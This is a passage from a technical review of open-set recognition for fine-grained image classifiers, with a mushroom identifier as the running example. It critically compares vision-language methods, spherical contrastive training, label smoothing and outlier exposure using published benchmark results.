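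Captions describe some fine-grained classes, such as field mushrooms and horse mushrooms, in much the same words, so the text encoder may place their names close together. The model then splits its probability between the two names, even for a clear photograph of one species. The developer cannot fix this by merging the names, because the user needs to know which species it is. A threshold low enough to accept these photographs will also accept unseen species that look similar.

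The wording of the names also matters. According to Dong and colleagues' survey, Parashar and colleagues improved classification by replacing scientific species names with common English ones. Another method replaces rare names with synonyms that appear more often in captions. Neither method helps with the thousands of moth species that have only a scientific name.

### When the right name is missing from the list

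Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that a model whose pretraining covered most everyday objects can still meet unknown classes, because it can only choose from the names the developer supplies. They define an unknown class as one missing from that list, whether or not it appeared in pretraining. This definition makes testing possible even when the pretraining data included the test classes, but a good result then doesn't show how the model handles classes that are missing from pretraining as well.

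One study ran six vision-language classifiers twice on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first run, the classifiers chose from all 1,000 class names, and in the second, the correct name was removed for each photograph, so every answer had to be wrong. A good score would be high for the correct answers from the first run and low for all answers from the second.

No model managed that. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct answers, fewer than six in ten accepted answers were correct. The published counts imply that the models accepted between 53% and 69% of the photographs whose correct name was missing. When the threshold was set so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, the models kept at most 11% of their correct answers. Some of the supposed errors may be valid labels, because many ImageNet photographs show a second listed object. The test does contain lookalikes,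 since removing one dog breed leaves more than a hundred others to confuse it with, but the results average them with easier cases.

For CLIP, the raw cosine had an AUROC of 72.2%, worse than the softmax probability's 79.7%. One might have expected the opposite, since a cosine measures absolute fit. Perhaps the cosine depends on a photograph's style as much as on the object, and the softmax cancels out the effect of style by comparing the scores for different names. The more accurate of the six models also tended to reject unseen categories better, as Vaze and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers.

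Accuracy and rejection both got worse when Miller and colleagues tried a mild version of the obvious remedy, which is to give the model every noun. They added names from WordNet that were related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely. The results worsened as the list grew, because the model can also match photographs of known classes to each new name.

### Names for everything else

A developer can instead add extra names, called negative labels, to detect unknown images. The system rejects a photograph if one of these labels fits it best. Miller and colleagues started with random strings such as "braxl". With 2,500 of them, ImageBind assigned a known class to 22,872 of the 50,000 photographs whose correct name was missing, down from all 50,000 without them, but its accuracy on known classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. With CLIP, most of the images rejected using the strings already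 had low scores, so a threshold would have rejected them anyway.

Meaningful names should work better. For the mushroom identifier, "yellow stainer" is the natural negative label, as long as the model places photographs of yellow stainers closer to that name than to "field mushroom". EOE asks a language model to suggest such names, while other methods pick thousands of words from a dictionary.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several of these methods on CUB with the same CLIP model. Within each group of related species in CUB, they made half the species known and half unknown. They also counted as unknown the many species that belong to no group, which are probably easier to reject. The table also includes their results for ImageNet, where the unknown images come from scenes, textures and other distant sources. The last two rows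 are versions of their own method.

| Method | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CUB | FPR95, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known names only | 90.2% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| Names from a language model (EOE) | 93.3% | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Negative labels (NEG) | 94.2% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Larger pool of negative labels (CSP) | 95.7% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Part names, whole image | 95.4% | 92.1% | 31.7% |
| Part names and located parts | 96.2% | 95.2% | 22.7% |

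Negative labels clearly help a model reject distant unknowns, but on birds they add at most 2.4 points of AUROC, and none of them lowers FPR95. An unknown bird that looks like a known one will not match a word far from every known name, and any word close enough to match it will also match the known bird.

### Describing the parts

Liu and colleagues' method, CoOD, uses CLIP without further training. It checks whether an object's parts fit the class that the whole image suggests.

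1. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, for example the head and wings of an indigo bunting.
2. The program finds the regions of the photograph that respond most strongly to each part's description, and blurs everything else.
3. CLIP encodes each of these partly blurred images and compares it with the part descriptions. The softmax turns this into a probability that the region shows the expected part.
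4. The program averages these probabilities over the parts of a class and multiplies the average by the probability of the class itself. The highest product over all classes is the score.
5. A second score checks whether the parts are arranged as in a small sample of training images. For birds it gets a weight of only 0.2, since related birds are built alike.

Suppose a yellow stainer gets a probability of 0.88 for "field mushroom", and its cap, ring and stem base get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the class probability by the average part probability, 0.63, gives a score of 0.56. A real field mushroom with a class probability of 0.95 and part probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.82. One mismatched part can therefore lower the score of an otherwise convincing match, as long as CLIP gives that part a low probability.

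On CUB, the full method raised AUROC from 75.4% to 95.2%. This would be a remarkable advance on lookalikes, but the details call for some caution. The faster version, which compares part names with whole-image features without locating any parts, reaches 92.1%, so most of the gain comes from the additional text. In a separate test with CUB's standard part annotations, using one part raised AUROC from 75.4% to 95.8%. Using four parts added less than a point, and with twelve it fell back to 95.9%.

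It is hard to see why one part description should add 20 points when thousands of negative labels add one point. Liu and colleagues also told the language model to include at least one rare or spurious part for every class, and performance on an ImageNet subset hardly changed. That may show robustness, but the content of the descriptions could also matter less than the method assumes. Dong and colleagues' survey mentions WaffleCLIP, in which adding random words to class names improved accuracy about as much as adding descriptions from a language model. Shuffling the part descriptions between species would test this for CoOD. If AUROC stayed above 90%, something other than the birds' parts would be responsible.

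Leakage is another concern. CUB's species are mostly familiar North American birds, and CLIP's training captions probably name nearly all of them, including the unknown half, so the result may not carry over to species that the captions leave out. The full method is also slow, handling 1.5 images per second on a fast graphics card, compared with 85 for the version without located parts and 89 for plain CLIP.

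### Learning a prompt for "unknown"

*The Finer the Better* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeeCLIP, which trains the text side of CLIP to recognise "hard unknowns" while keeping both encoders frozen. For each known class, SeeCLIP learns to pick out four informative regions, such as a dog's ears and nose, and adds their features to the phrase containing the class name. It also learns one phrase for "unknown" and rejects an image if that phrase is the best match, so it needs no separate threshold.

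The unknown phrase must lie close enough to the known classes to match images that resemble them, but not so close that it matches images of the known classes themselves. One term in the loss is meant to push the phrase away from images of known classes, while another keeps it near the average of the known phrases. As printed, the first term decreases as similarity rises, so minimizing it would pull the phrase toward those images. The formula fits the description only if "sim" stands for a distance.

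Training also uses generated images that resemble a known class overall but differ in a detail. To make them, the program adds noise to the class's region features and feeds the result to an image generator, along with an instruction to avoid the known class names.

Wang and colleagues report the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown images, averaged over five datasets. They give 95.7% for SeeCLIP and 90.8% for its closest competitor, a gap of about five points. But the competitor's five listed results average 93.4%, which reduces the gap to 2.3 points. The datasets also poorly match the method's aim. One has seven categories, including dogs, horses and elephants, another has five, and the largest has 126 categories of general objects. The paper uses Siamese and Persian cats as motivation, but none of its tests measures whether the system can reject an unseen breed or species.

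### Asking a multimodal model

Large multimodal models answer questions about images in ordinary language, so they are not limited to a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a yellow stainer, such a model could output "yellow stainer", and a program could reject the photograph because that name is not among the three edible species. Here, knowledge of the unknown class from pretraining is an advantage, but how much it helps depends on how reliable it is.

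Recent evidence is mixed. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that these models remain unreliable at distinctions within a broad category. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on the harder subset of images, and newer models were not always better. *Fine-R1* (2026) is more encouraging. A model trained to reason step by step about fine-grained categories, with four images per category, reached 85.7% accuracy on categories left out of that training, 9.3 points more than Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of similar size. But those categories appear to have been left out only of this last round of training, and in that test the model could choose from a list that included the correct name.

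These results all concern naming, and a model that names categories well may still be bad at rejecting unseen ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) shows how an evaluation can hide the difference. It gave models a list of classes, recorded how often their answers were not on it, and then rescored the answers after replacing each unlisted one with the listed name closest in meaning. For one model, LLaVA-OV, this raised accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. The replacement is fair when every image shows a listed class, but in a mushroom identifier it could change a correct but unlisted "yellow stainer" to "field mushroom".

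A developer who wants to use such a model should therefore test the whole procedure on photographs of both species. In one version, the developer gives the model the list of edible species and the option "none of these". In another, the developer asks for a name without giving options and checks it against the list, accepting only exact synonyms. The test should record how many yellow stainers the system labels as an edible species and how many edible mushrooms it rejects. The free answers also show whether the model correctly named the yellow stainer or merely failed to recognise a field mushroom.

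## Training features that keep lookalikes apart

For a developer who can train or fine-tune the encoder, the simplest option is ordinary classification training with cross-entropy, done as well as possible. Vaze and colleagues (2021) asked whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need for open-set recognition, and found no reason in their evidence to think otherwise. Later methods arrange the features more deliberately, to try to leave room between the known classes for unknown ones.

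### How closely accuracy and rejection go together

Vaze and colleagues found in several comparisons that more accurate classifiers were better at rejection, although one might expect their tighter fit to the training classes to make them worse. A correlation of 1 between accuracy and AUROC would mean that the two rise together in a straight line.

| Models compared | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
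|---|---|
| Three training methods on the older small benchmarks | 0.95 |
| One network on TinyImageNet, trained with different recipes | 0.93 |
| Different architectures on ImageNet, hard unknown classes | 0.88 |
| Different architectures on ImageNet, easy unknown classes | 0.63 |
| ResNets only on ImageNet, hard / easy | 0.99 / 1.00 |

The 0.95 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools several datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts. The pooled correlation would therefore be high even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset. The comparisons on TinyImageNet alone and on ImageNet avoid this problem.

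A high correlation also doesn't show how good rejection becomes when accuracy is nearly perfect. On Stanford Cars, the classifier labelled 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its OSCR on the hard unknown cars was only 81.1%. AUROC can exceed OSCR by at most the share of mislabelled known images, here 2.9 points, so it was at most 84%, which means the classifier ranked at least 16% of the pairs of known and unknown images the wrong way round. Vaze and colleagues note that the trend on the small benchmarks is less clear at very high accuracies.

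The calibration argument covers only known classes, but they also offer an explanation based on the length of the feature vector. Suppose a training photograph of a field mushroom gets logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. The correct class then has a probability of 0.67. Doubling every feature doubles the logits and raises that probability to 0.87, so training lengthens the vector. If the logits are instead 1, 2 and 0, the classifier is wrong, and doubling them lowers the correct class's probability from 0.24 to 0.12. Halving them raises it to 0.31, so training shortens the vector.

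A well-trained network therefore produces long feature vectors for images it can classify confidently and short ones for images it can't. Vaze and colleagues expect images from new categories to produce short vectors. That is plausible for a puffball, but not for a yellow stainer whose photograph looks like a clear photograph of a field mushroom.

### What a better recipe achieves

Ordinary training can still bring large gains. Vaze and colleagues improved a small network on TinyImageNet one step at a time, using the maximum logit as the score.

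| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs with a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the images (RandAugment) | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

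From 100 epochs to the step before label smoothing, accuracy rises by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, then adds 4.6 points of AUROC and 1.7 points of accuracy, so it evidently affects rejection in some way other than by improving accuracy. But on the other small datasets, Vaze and colleagues got their best results without it.

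These steps also raised the baseline used to judge earlier progress. For years, papers had compared new methods with a softmax baseline that scored 57.7% on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to networks trained for only 30 epochs. Their own simplest version, trained for 100 epochs, reached 68.9% with the same scoring rule.

They then trained ARPL, one of the strongest specialised methods at the time, with the improved recipe. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class. The further an image lies from this point, the higher its score for the class. A variant also generates confusing examples to stand in for unknown classes. On the older benchmarks, this variant and plain cross-entropy differed by 0.03 points in average AUROC.

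Training with the generated examples took too much computation on the fine-grained datasets, so Vaze and colleagues used the simpler ARPL there. On the hard unknown classes, its AUROC was 3.8 points below that of plain cross-entropy on CUB and 4.6 points below on aircraft, but 1.2 points above on ImageNet. ARPL also had a slightly higher OSCR on the hard unknown cars. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They provide no evidence that ARPL's extra complexity helps with lookalikes in particular.

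### Placing images on a sphere

Cross-entropy only trains the correct logit to exceed the others, while spherical training also controls where images lie relative to one another. It divides each feature vector by its length, which puts every image on the surface of a sphere, and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Its loss combines an alignment term, which pulls each image towards its own class, with a uniformity term, which spreads images over the sphere.

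Supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by comparing images within a training batch. For images i and j with vectors z_i and z_j, it computes

P_ij = exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_(n≠i) exp(z_i · z_n / τ)

where the temperature τ is a small constant. The loss for image i is the average of −log P_ij over the other images of the same class. Written out, it is

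L_i = −(1/τ) Σ_j S_ij (z_i · z_j) + log Σ_(n≠i) exp(z_i · z_n / τ)

where S_ij is one divided by the number of those images if j belongs to the same class as i, and zero otherwise. The first term is alignment and the second is uniformity.

Suppose an image of a field mushroom has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with another field mushroom, 0.8 with a horse mushroom and 0.1 with a chanterelle. With τ = 0.1, the three values of P are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002. The uniformity term pushes the field mushroom away from each image in proportion to P, so the push from the horse mushroom is over a thousand times the push from the chanterelle. Training therefore concentrates on separating the known classes that are easiest to confuse. This helps with the yellow stainer if the detail that separates field from horse mushrooms also distinguishes it, but training doesn't push the yellow stainer away directly because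 it is not in the batch.

ConOSR (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2023) adds Mixup to this loss. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 60% field mushroom and 40% chanterelle gets a label in the same proportions, so the network learns to put ambiguous images between the classes.

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, replace the comparison between images with a comparison between an image and a learned vector μ_k for each class. The loss keeps the same form:

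L_i = −(1/τ) Σ_k S_ik (z_i · μ_k) + log Σ_k exp(z_i · μ_k / τ)

Here S_ik is the label that image i carries for class k. SpHOR also penalises class vectors that are not at right angles to one another, to discourage features that several classes share. Lang and colleagues used a label tree in their adversarial loss for the same purpose. SpHOR needs no tree, but it treats all pairs of classes alike.

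After this training, the developer freezes the encoder and trains an ordinary linear classifier on its features at their original lengths. SpHOR needs less computation than SupCon for large batches because it compares each image with a fixed number of classes rather than with every other image in the batch. It also works better with small batches. On the aircraft data, SpHOR without Mixup kept an OSCR of 81.8% with batches of 16 images, while SupCon's fell to 62.9%.

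### How much the sphere contributes

In their 2026 work on SmoothOperator, Bahavan and colleagues trained all these methods with the same ResNet-50 and pretraining. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on the hard unknown classes, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | CUB | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 1.1 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |
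| SupCon | 68.8 ± 0.3 | 74.8 ± 1.3 | 78.7 ± 1.1 |
| SpHOR without Mixup | 70.1 ± 0.3 | 74.1 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 0.6 |
| ConOSR (with Mixup) | 70.6 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 80.9 ± 0.7 |
| SpHOR (with Mixup) | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 78.0 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 1.0 |

Without Mixup, the spherical methods do about as well as cross-entropy. SpHOR scores 1.7 points higher on birds but about one point lower on both aircraft and cars. Adding Mixup raises the scores of SupCon and SpHOR by roughly two to four points on every dataset. Most of the advantage over cross-entropy in this comparison therefore comes from Mixup, which blends images and does not require spherical features.

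The 2025 experiments added Mixup to plain cross-entropy, using an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and the maximum logit as the score. AUROC on the hard classes rose from 74.0% to 78.0% on CUB, from 73.7% to 75.3% on aircraft and from 76.6% to 82.4% on cars. SpHOR reached 83.3%, 81.1% and 83.1%, so the sphere seems to add five or six points on CUB and aircraft in that setting, and less than one on cars. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because the cross-entropy networks used settings that Vaze and colleagues had chosen for a different pretrained encoder, while SpHOR took its learning rate from SupCon.

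That explanation is even more likely for the networks trained from random weights, where cross-entropy with Mixup classified only 56.9% of the known birds correctly, against 82.7% for SpHOR. Vaze and colleagues had set a very low learning rate, suited to adjusting an encoder that is already trained. A network starting from random weights would probably learn too little at that rate, and the comparison would then reflect the learning rate more than the shape of the feature space.

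There is little evidence that right angles between class vectors help. With ImageNet pretraining, the penalty slightly lowered hard-class AUROC on all three datasets. Without pretraining, it raised hard-class AUROC on CUB from 75.2% to 77.5% but lowered it on aircraft from 82.6% to 81.5%. The benefit may be small because separate directions for field and horse mushrooms reduce what those two classes share, but a yellow stainer can still have every feature in the field mushroom's own direction.

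### Softer labels

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing mixes this with an even spread over all C classes:

y′_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε / C

With three classes and ε = 0.3, the label for a field mushroom becomes 0.8 for field mushroom, 0.1 for horse mushroom and 0.1 for chanterelle. The network can no longer lower its loss by pushing the correct probability towards 1. In a spherical loss, smoothing changes the alignment term but not the uniformity term. It weakens the pull towards the correct class and adds a small pull towards the others.

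Smoothing helps with easy unknown classes more reliably than with lookalikes. Bahavan and colleagues tested it in SpHOR in 2025, both with and without Mixup. The table shows AUROC averaged over birds, cars and aircraft.

| Added to SpHOR | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| Label smoothing | 90.2% | 79.1% |
| Mixup | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Both | 93.0% | 83.2% |

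Smoothing alone raised AUROC by 3.3 points on the easy classes and lowered it by 0.3 on the hard ones. The SupCon results from 2026 were similar. Smoothing improved all three easy splits, by 1.8 to 3.1 points, but only one hard split, CUB, by 2.3 points. On the other hard splits, the score fell by 0.7 points for aircraft and stayed level for cars.

Measurements of the features suggest why smoothing and Mixup work better together. Bahavan and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the features of each unknown test image and those of the most similar known image, then averaged over the unknown images. They also measured how well the length of the feature vector alone separates known from unknown images. On CUB, smoothing alone raised the AUROC of length from 71% to 79%, but it also raised the average cosine from 0.69 to 0.75, which means the features of unknown birds pointed in directions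 closer to those of known birds. Mixup alone lowered the cosine to 0.63 and the AUROC to 65%. With both, the AUROC was 79%, the same as with smoothing alone, and the cosine was lower, at 0.71.

The combination made unknown birds easier to recognise by the length of their vectors, but their directions were slightly closer to those of known birds than with neither change. A score that ignores length would lose much of the benefit.

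### Smoothing each image by a different amount

SmoothOperator starts from the observation that a single value of ε treats all training images alike. A field mushroom that already lies well inside its class gets the same label as one that the network almost classifies as a horse mushroom. Bahavan and colleagues argue that the clear image needs only a weaker pull towards its class, which should reduce overfitting, and that the doubtful one needs a stronger pull.

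To tell the two apart, they train a small linear classifier alongside the encoder without letting it influence the features. For each image, they take the highest probability among the wrong classes and subtract the probability of the correct class, p_c:

u = max over k ≠ c of p_k − p_c

The margin u is close to −1 for a clear image and positive for a misclassified one. The smoothing for that image is then

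ε_i = 2ε / (1 + exp(|α| u))

where α sets how strongly the margin matters. With α = 0, every image gets the original ε.

For example, a photograph of a field mushroom might have probabilities of 0.90 for field mushroom, 0.08 for horse mushroom and 0.02 for chanterelle, with ε set to 0.3 and α to 2.

1. The margin is 0.08 − 0.90 = −0.82.
2. Multiplying by α gives −1.64, and exp(−1.64) is 0.194.
3. The smoothing is 0.6 / 1.194 = 0.50.
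4. The label becomes 0.50 + 0.50/3 = 0.67 for field mushroom and 0.17 for each of the others.

With fixed smoothing, the label would have been 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the classifier had instead favoured horse mushroom by 0.55 to 0.40, the margin would have been 0.15, the smoothing 0.26, and the correct class's share of the label 0.83.

The headline gain of up to 4.7% is a relative increase in OSCR, from 64.5% to 67.5%, or three points, for SupCon on hard aircraft classes with one scoring rule. Most gains are much smaller. The next table gives AUROC on the hard classes before and after adding SmoothOperator, using the maximum logit as the score.

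| Method | CUB | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 68.7 ± 0.1 → 69.2 ± 1.0 | 75.4 ± 1.4 → 76.9 ± 1.8 | 79.1 ± 1.0 → 79.0 ± 0.7 |
| ConOSR | 69.9 ± 0.6 → 70.3 ± 0.3 | 77.6 ± 1.5 → 77.5 ± 1.1 | 80.9 ± 0.6 → 80.9 ± 0.9 |
| SpHOR | 70.9 ± 0.4 → 71.5 ± 0.5 | 76.9 ± 0.2 → 77.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 0.9 → 81.3 ± 0.3 |

Only SpHOR's 0.6-point gain on CUB is larger than the spread of both sets of runs. The comparison is a little more reliable than the spreads suggest, because each pair of runs used the same random seed, so chance effects may partly cancel. Still, three pairs is a small sample, and six of the nine changes are under half a point.

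Choosing the right images for extra smoothing probably also matters little. The network becomes confident about most images as training goes on, so the average smoothing rises. For SpHOR on CUB, it rose from 0.3 to 0.52. Bahavan and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every image in a batch received the batch's average smoothing. Averaged over four scores and all combinations of method and dataset, SmoothOperator raised OSCR on the hard classes by about 0.54 points over fixed smoothing, and the control's gain was only 0.05 points smaller.

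Another control reversed the order, giving the most smoothing to the images that should have received the least. It scored 0.34 points below SmoothOperator but still about 0.2 points above fixed smoothing. The gain on lookalikes seems to come mostly from increasing the smoothing as training proceeds. A run with ε fixed at 0.5 from the start would show whether the gradual increase is necessary.

The choice of α may have limited the results. Bahavan and colleagues rightly tuned it without using the test classes, but their stand-in unknown images came from a different dataset, which for the bird classifier meant cars. The α that best separates birds from cars may not be the best for separating one bird species from another. A few held-out bird species would have been a closer substitute.

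### What label smoothing does to mistakes on known classes

A mushroom identifier can also harm someone by confusing two known species. Selective classification addresses this problem by using the classifier's confidence to reject images of known classes that it would otherwise mislabel. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently makes this kind of rejection worse.

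Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label the pixels of street scenes, changing only the amount of label smoothing between runs. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy slightly when the networks accepted every input. As the acceptance threshold rose, the smoothed networks did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and more smoothing widened the gap. When only 1% errors were allowed among accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

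They attribute this to how smoothing changes the training signal. In cross-entropy training, each step changes the logit of class k in proportion to y_k − p_k. Replacing y_k with the smoothed label adds ε(1/C − y_k) to this difference. For the mushroom identifier with ε = 0.3, the added term for the highest logit is −0.2 when the prediction is right and +0.1 when it is wrong. Smoothing thus holds down the highest logit more where the network is usually right than where it often errs, which brings the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

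This is consistent with the gains in open-set recognition, because the usual metrics there don't measure the harm. AUROC doesn't depend on class labels, and OSCR doesn't change when a mislabelled image moves up or down the ranking, as photograph G did in the ten-photograph test set. A network can therefore score better on both metrics while becoming more confident when it mislabels horse mushrooms as field mushrooms.

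The finding may apply less to SpHOR and SmoothOperator, which smooth labels only while training the encoder and then fit the final classifier with ordinary labels. But SmoothOperator smooths labels most for the clearest images, which should make the problem worse by Xia and colleagues' account. Bahavan and colleagues report accuracy, AUROC and OSCR, which don't show whether the finding applies here.

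A developer can test whether label smoothing hurts a particular system by training with and without it, setting both thresholds to accept the same share of known photographs, and counting how many accepted photographs get the wrong name. Downloaded classifiers are worth checking too, because Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it. They also found that rescaling the logits after training removes most of the damage, so a developer with a smoothed classifier doesn't always have to retrain it.

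### Why published scores cannot be ranked together

All the figures in the next table are AUROCs on the same hard bird species in CUB, using a ResNet-50.

| Training | Where reported | Starting point | Score | Known birds labelled correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Vaze and colleagues, 2021 | Places, without labels | Logit | 86.2% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy | SpHOR, 2025 | ImageNet | Logit | 85.2% | 74.0% |
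| Cross-entropy | SpHOR, 2025 | Random weights | Logit | 53.2% | 61.8% |
| Cross-entropy | SmoothOperator, 2026 | Places, with labels | Softmax | not reported | 68.4% |
| SpHOR | SpHOR, 2025 | ImageNet | Logit | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| SpHOR | SpHOR, 2025 | Random weights | Logit | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| SpHOR | SmoothOperator, 2026 | Places, with labels | Logit | 77.1% | 70.9% |

Reported results vary across papers by more than 17 points for cross-entropy and more than 12 for SpHOR. SpHOR does better than cross-entropy within each of the later papers, even though its 2026 figure is eight points worse than the 2021 figure for cross-entropy.

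The choice of score explains little of the difference between 79.3% and 68.4%. In the 2026 experiments, replacing softmax with the maximum logit lowered the hard CUB result by about 0.1 points for SupCon and 1.3 for SpHOR. The training recipes differ far more. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 epochs on images 448 pixels wide, while the 2026 experiments used 200 epochs and images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking an image can erase the markings that distinguish two sparrows, so resolution is a likely cause, but no experiment here has varied it separately.

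Pretraining also affects how well a classifier rejects unknown categories. The 2025 team could not obtain the encoder that Vaze and colleagues had started from, so they used one pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was only one point lower, but AUROC on the hard species was more than five points lower, even though ImageNet's labels include bird species, which should have made the unknown birds easier to reject. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can evidently differ in rejection by more than the gains reported for most new training methods.

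A developer choosing between training methods should rerun plain cross-entropy on the same data, with the same starting encoder, image size, random image changes and number of epochs, and tune its learning rate separately. If the new method uses Mixup or label smoothing, the baseline should too. Each method needs several runs to show whether a difference between methods exceeds the spread between runs. A single fine-grained run took Vaze and colleagues one to two days. If there is only time for a few runs, it makes sense to test SpHOR and cross-entropy with Mixup, because the differences among the other methods are mostly too small to detect with three runs.

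## Training on images from outside the known categories

SupCon and SpHOR cannot directly push the yellow stainer away from the field mushroom because their training batches contain no yellow stainers. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known categories to each batch and trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it under that name in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the same year Dhamija and colleagues published a similar loss.

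The added images are called outliers or auxiliary images, and they need no labels. Each one gets the same target, a probability of 1/K for each of the K known classes. The loss is

L = mean over known images of [−log p_y(x)] + β · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

where y is the correct class of a known image and β sets the weight of the outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a more general form for models that are not classifiers.

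Suppose a puffball is one of the outliers and gets logits of 4, 1 and 0.5, which give "field mushroom" a probability of 0.93. Its loss is 2.24, and the lowest possible loss is 1.10, reached when all three probabilities are one third. Training lowers the field mushroom logit in proportion to 0.93 − 0.33 and raises the other two. If the logits could move freely, all three would converge to their average of 1.83, which would lower both the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit.

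An ordinary classifier can be highly confident in parts of feature space where it had no training images. Outlier exposure lowers its confidence where the outliers lie, so the region where the system accepts images shrinks towards the known classes. How far it shrinks depends on how close the outliers are to those classes. For example, field mushrooms might range from 0 to 1 on a single feature, with yellow stainers around 1.5 and the outliers between 8 and 10. A classifier whose confidence drops at 5 would satisfy the loss perfectly and still accept every yellow stainer.

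### Why distant outliers miss lookalikes

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested this on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each dataset had 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 unknown ones. Their outliers were web photographs found by searching for ImageNet's category names. They removed 491,000 images related to the four subjects so that training would not reveal the test classes.

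On birds, outlier exposure raised the rejection rate for distant unknown images (aircraft, cars and butterflies) from 69% to 98%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. For unseen bird species, the rate fell from 22% to 21%. On the other three datasets, outlier exposure also brought large or moderate gains on distant images and small losses on lookalikes.

To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions. The outliers surrounded the distant test images, but many of the unseen species lay close to the known classes or inside them, where there were few outliers. Training on the hardest outliers in the web collection did not solve this. It lowered the rejection of lookalikes by 3.1 points for aircraft, 4.9 for cars and 2.3 for birds. (The published butterfly figures repeat those for cars, evidently by mistake.)

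### Blended and synthetic outliers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MixOE, blends a known image with an outlier and lowers the target confidence in proportion:

x̃ = λ x_known + (1 − λ) x_outlier

ỹ = λ y_known + (1 − λ) U

Here U gives every known class a probability of 1/K, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% field mushroom and 30% sofa gets a target of 0.8 for field mushroom and 0.1 for each of the other two classes. Label smoothing with ε = 0.3 would give the same target, but MixOE smooths more when the image contains more of the outlier. A second version pastes a patch of one image onto the other.

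The table compares the cut-and-paste version with the other two kinds of training. Each cell gives the share of distant unknown images rejected, then the share of lookalikes rejected, both averaged over three splits.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2% / 21.4% | 98.8% / 20.1% | 99.3% / 29.5% |
| Cars | 87.4% / 56.1% | 99.9% / 52.5% | 99.9% / 68.9% |
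| Butterflies | 88.5% / 32.8% | 93.4% / 31.0% | 93.9% / 40.2% |
| Birds | 68.7% / 22.4% | 98.0% / 21.4% | 91.9% / 26.7% |

MixOE improved the rejection of lookalikes on all four datasets and raised accuracy on known classes by about one percentage point on average. It still accepted 73% of the photographs of birds from unseen categories.

The reason this works is less clear. A field mushroom with a patch of sofa pasted over it looks nothing like a yellow stainer, and the evidence that the blends fill the right region comes from the two-dimensional plots. Blending known images only with each other also improved the rejection of lookalikes, though by less, so part of the gain probably comes from blending in general. When Zhang and colleagues simply added blending between known images to ordinary outlier exposure, accuracy fell by up to 10 points and the rejection of lookalikes by up to 20.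 They attribute this to conflicting targets for images with similar features.

Other methods generate outliers near the known classes. Zhang and colleagues describe an early one that trained an image generator to do this, and note that Hendrycks and colleagues later got better results with varied real images. VOS fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from it, but it had trouble even with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Chen, Lang and colleagues tested OpenGAN, which trains a generator on the classifier's features, on the moths of Open-Insect. Its AUROC on local unknown species was 41% to 53%, about the same as guessing.

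*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary outlier exposure with DOE and DAL, two methods that make real outliers harder. With 100 CIFAR classes as the known categories, FPR95 on near unknowns was 31% for ordinary outlier exposure, 38% for DOE and 35% for DAL. With 200 ImageNet classes, the three methods were within about two points of each other.

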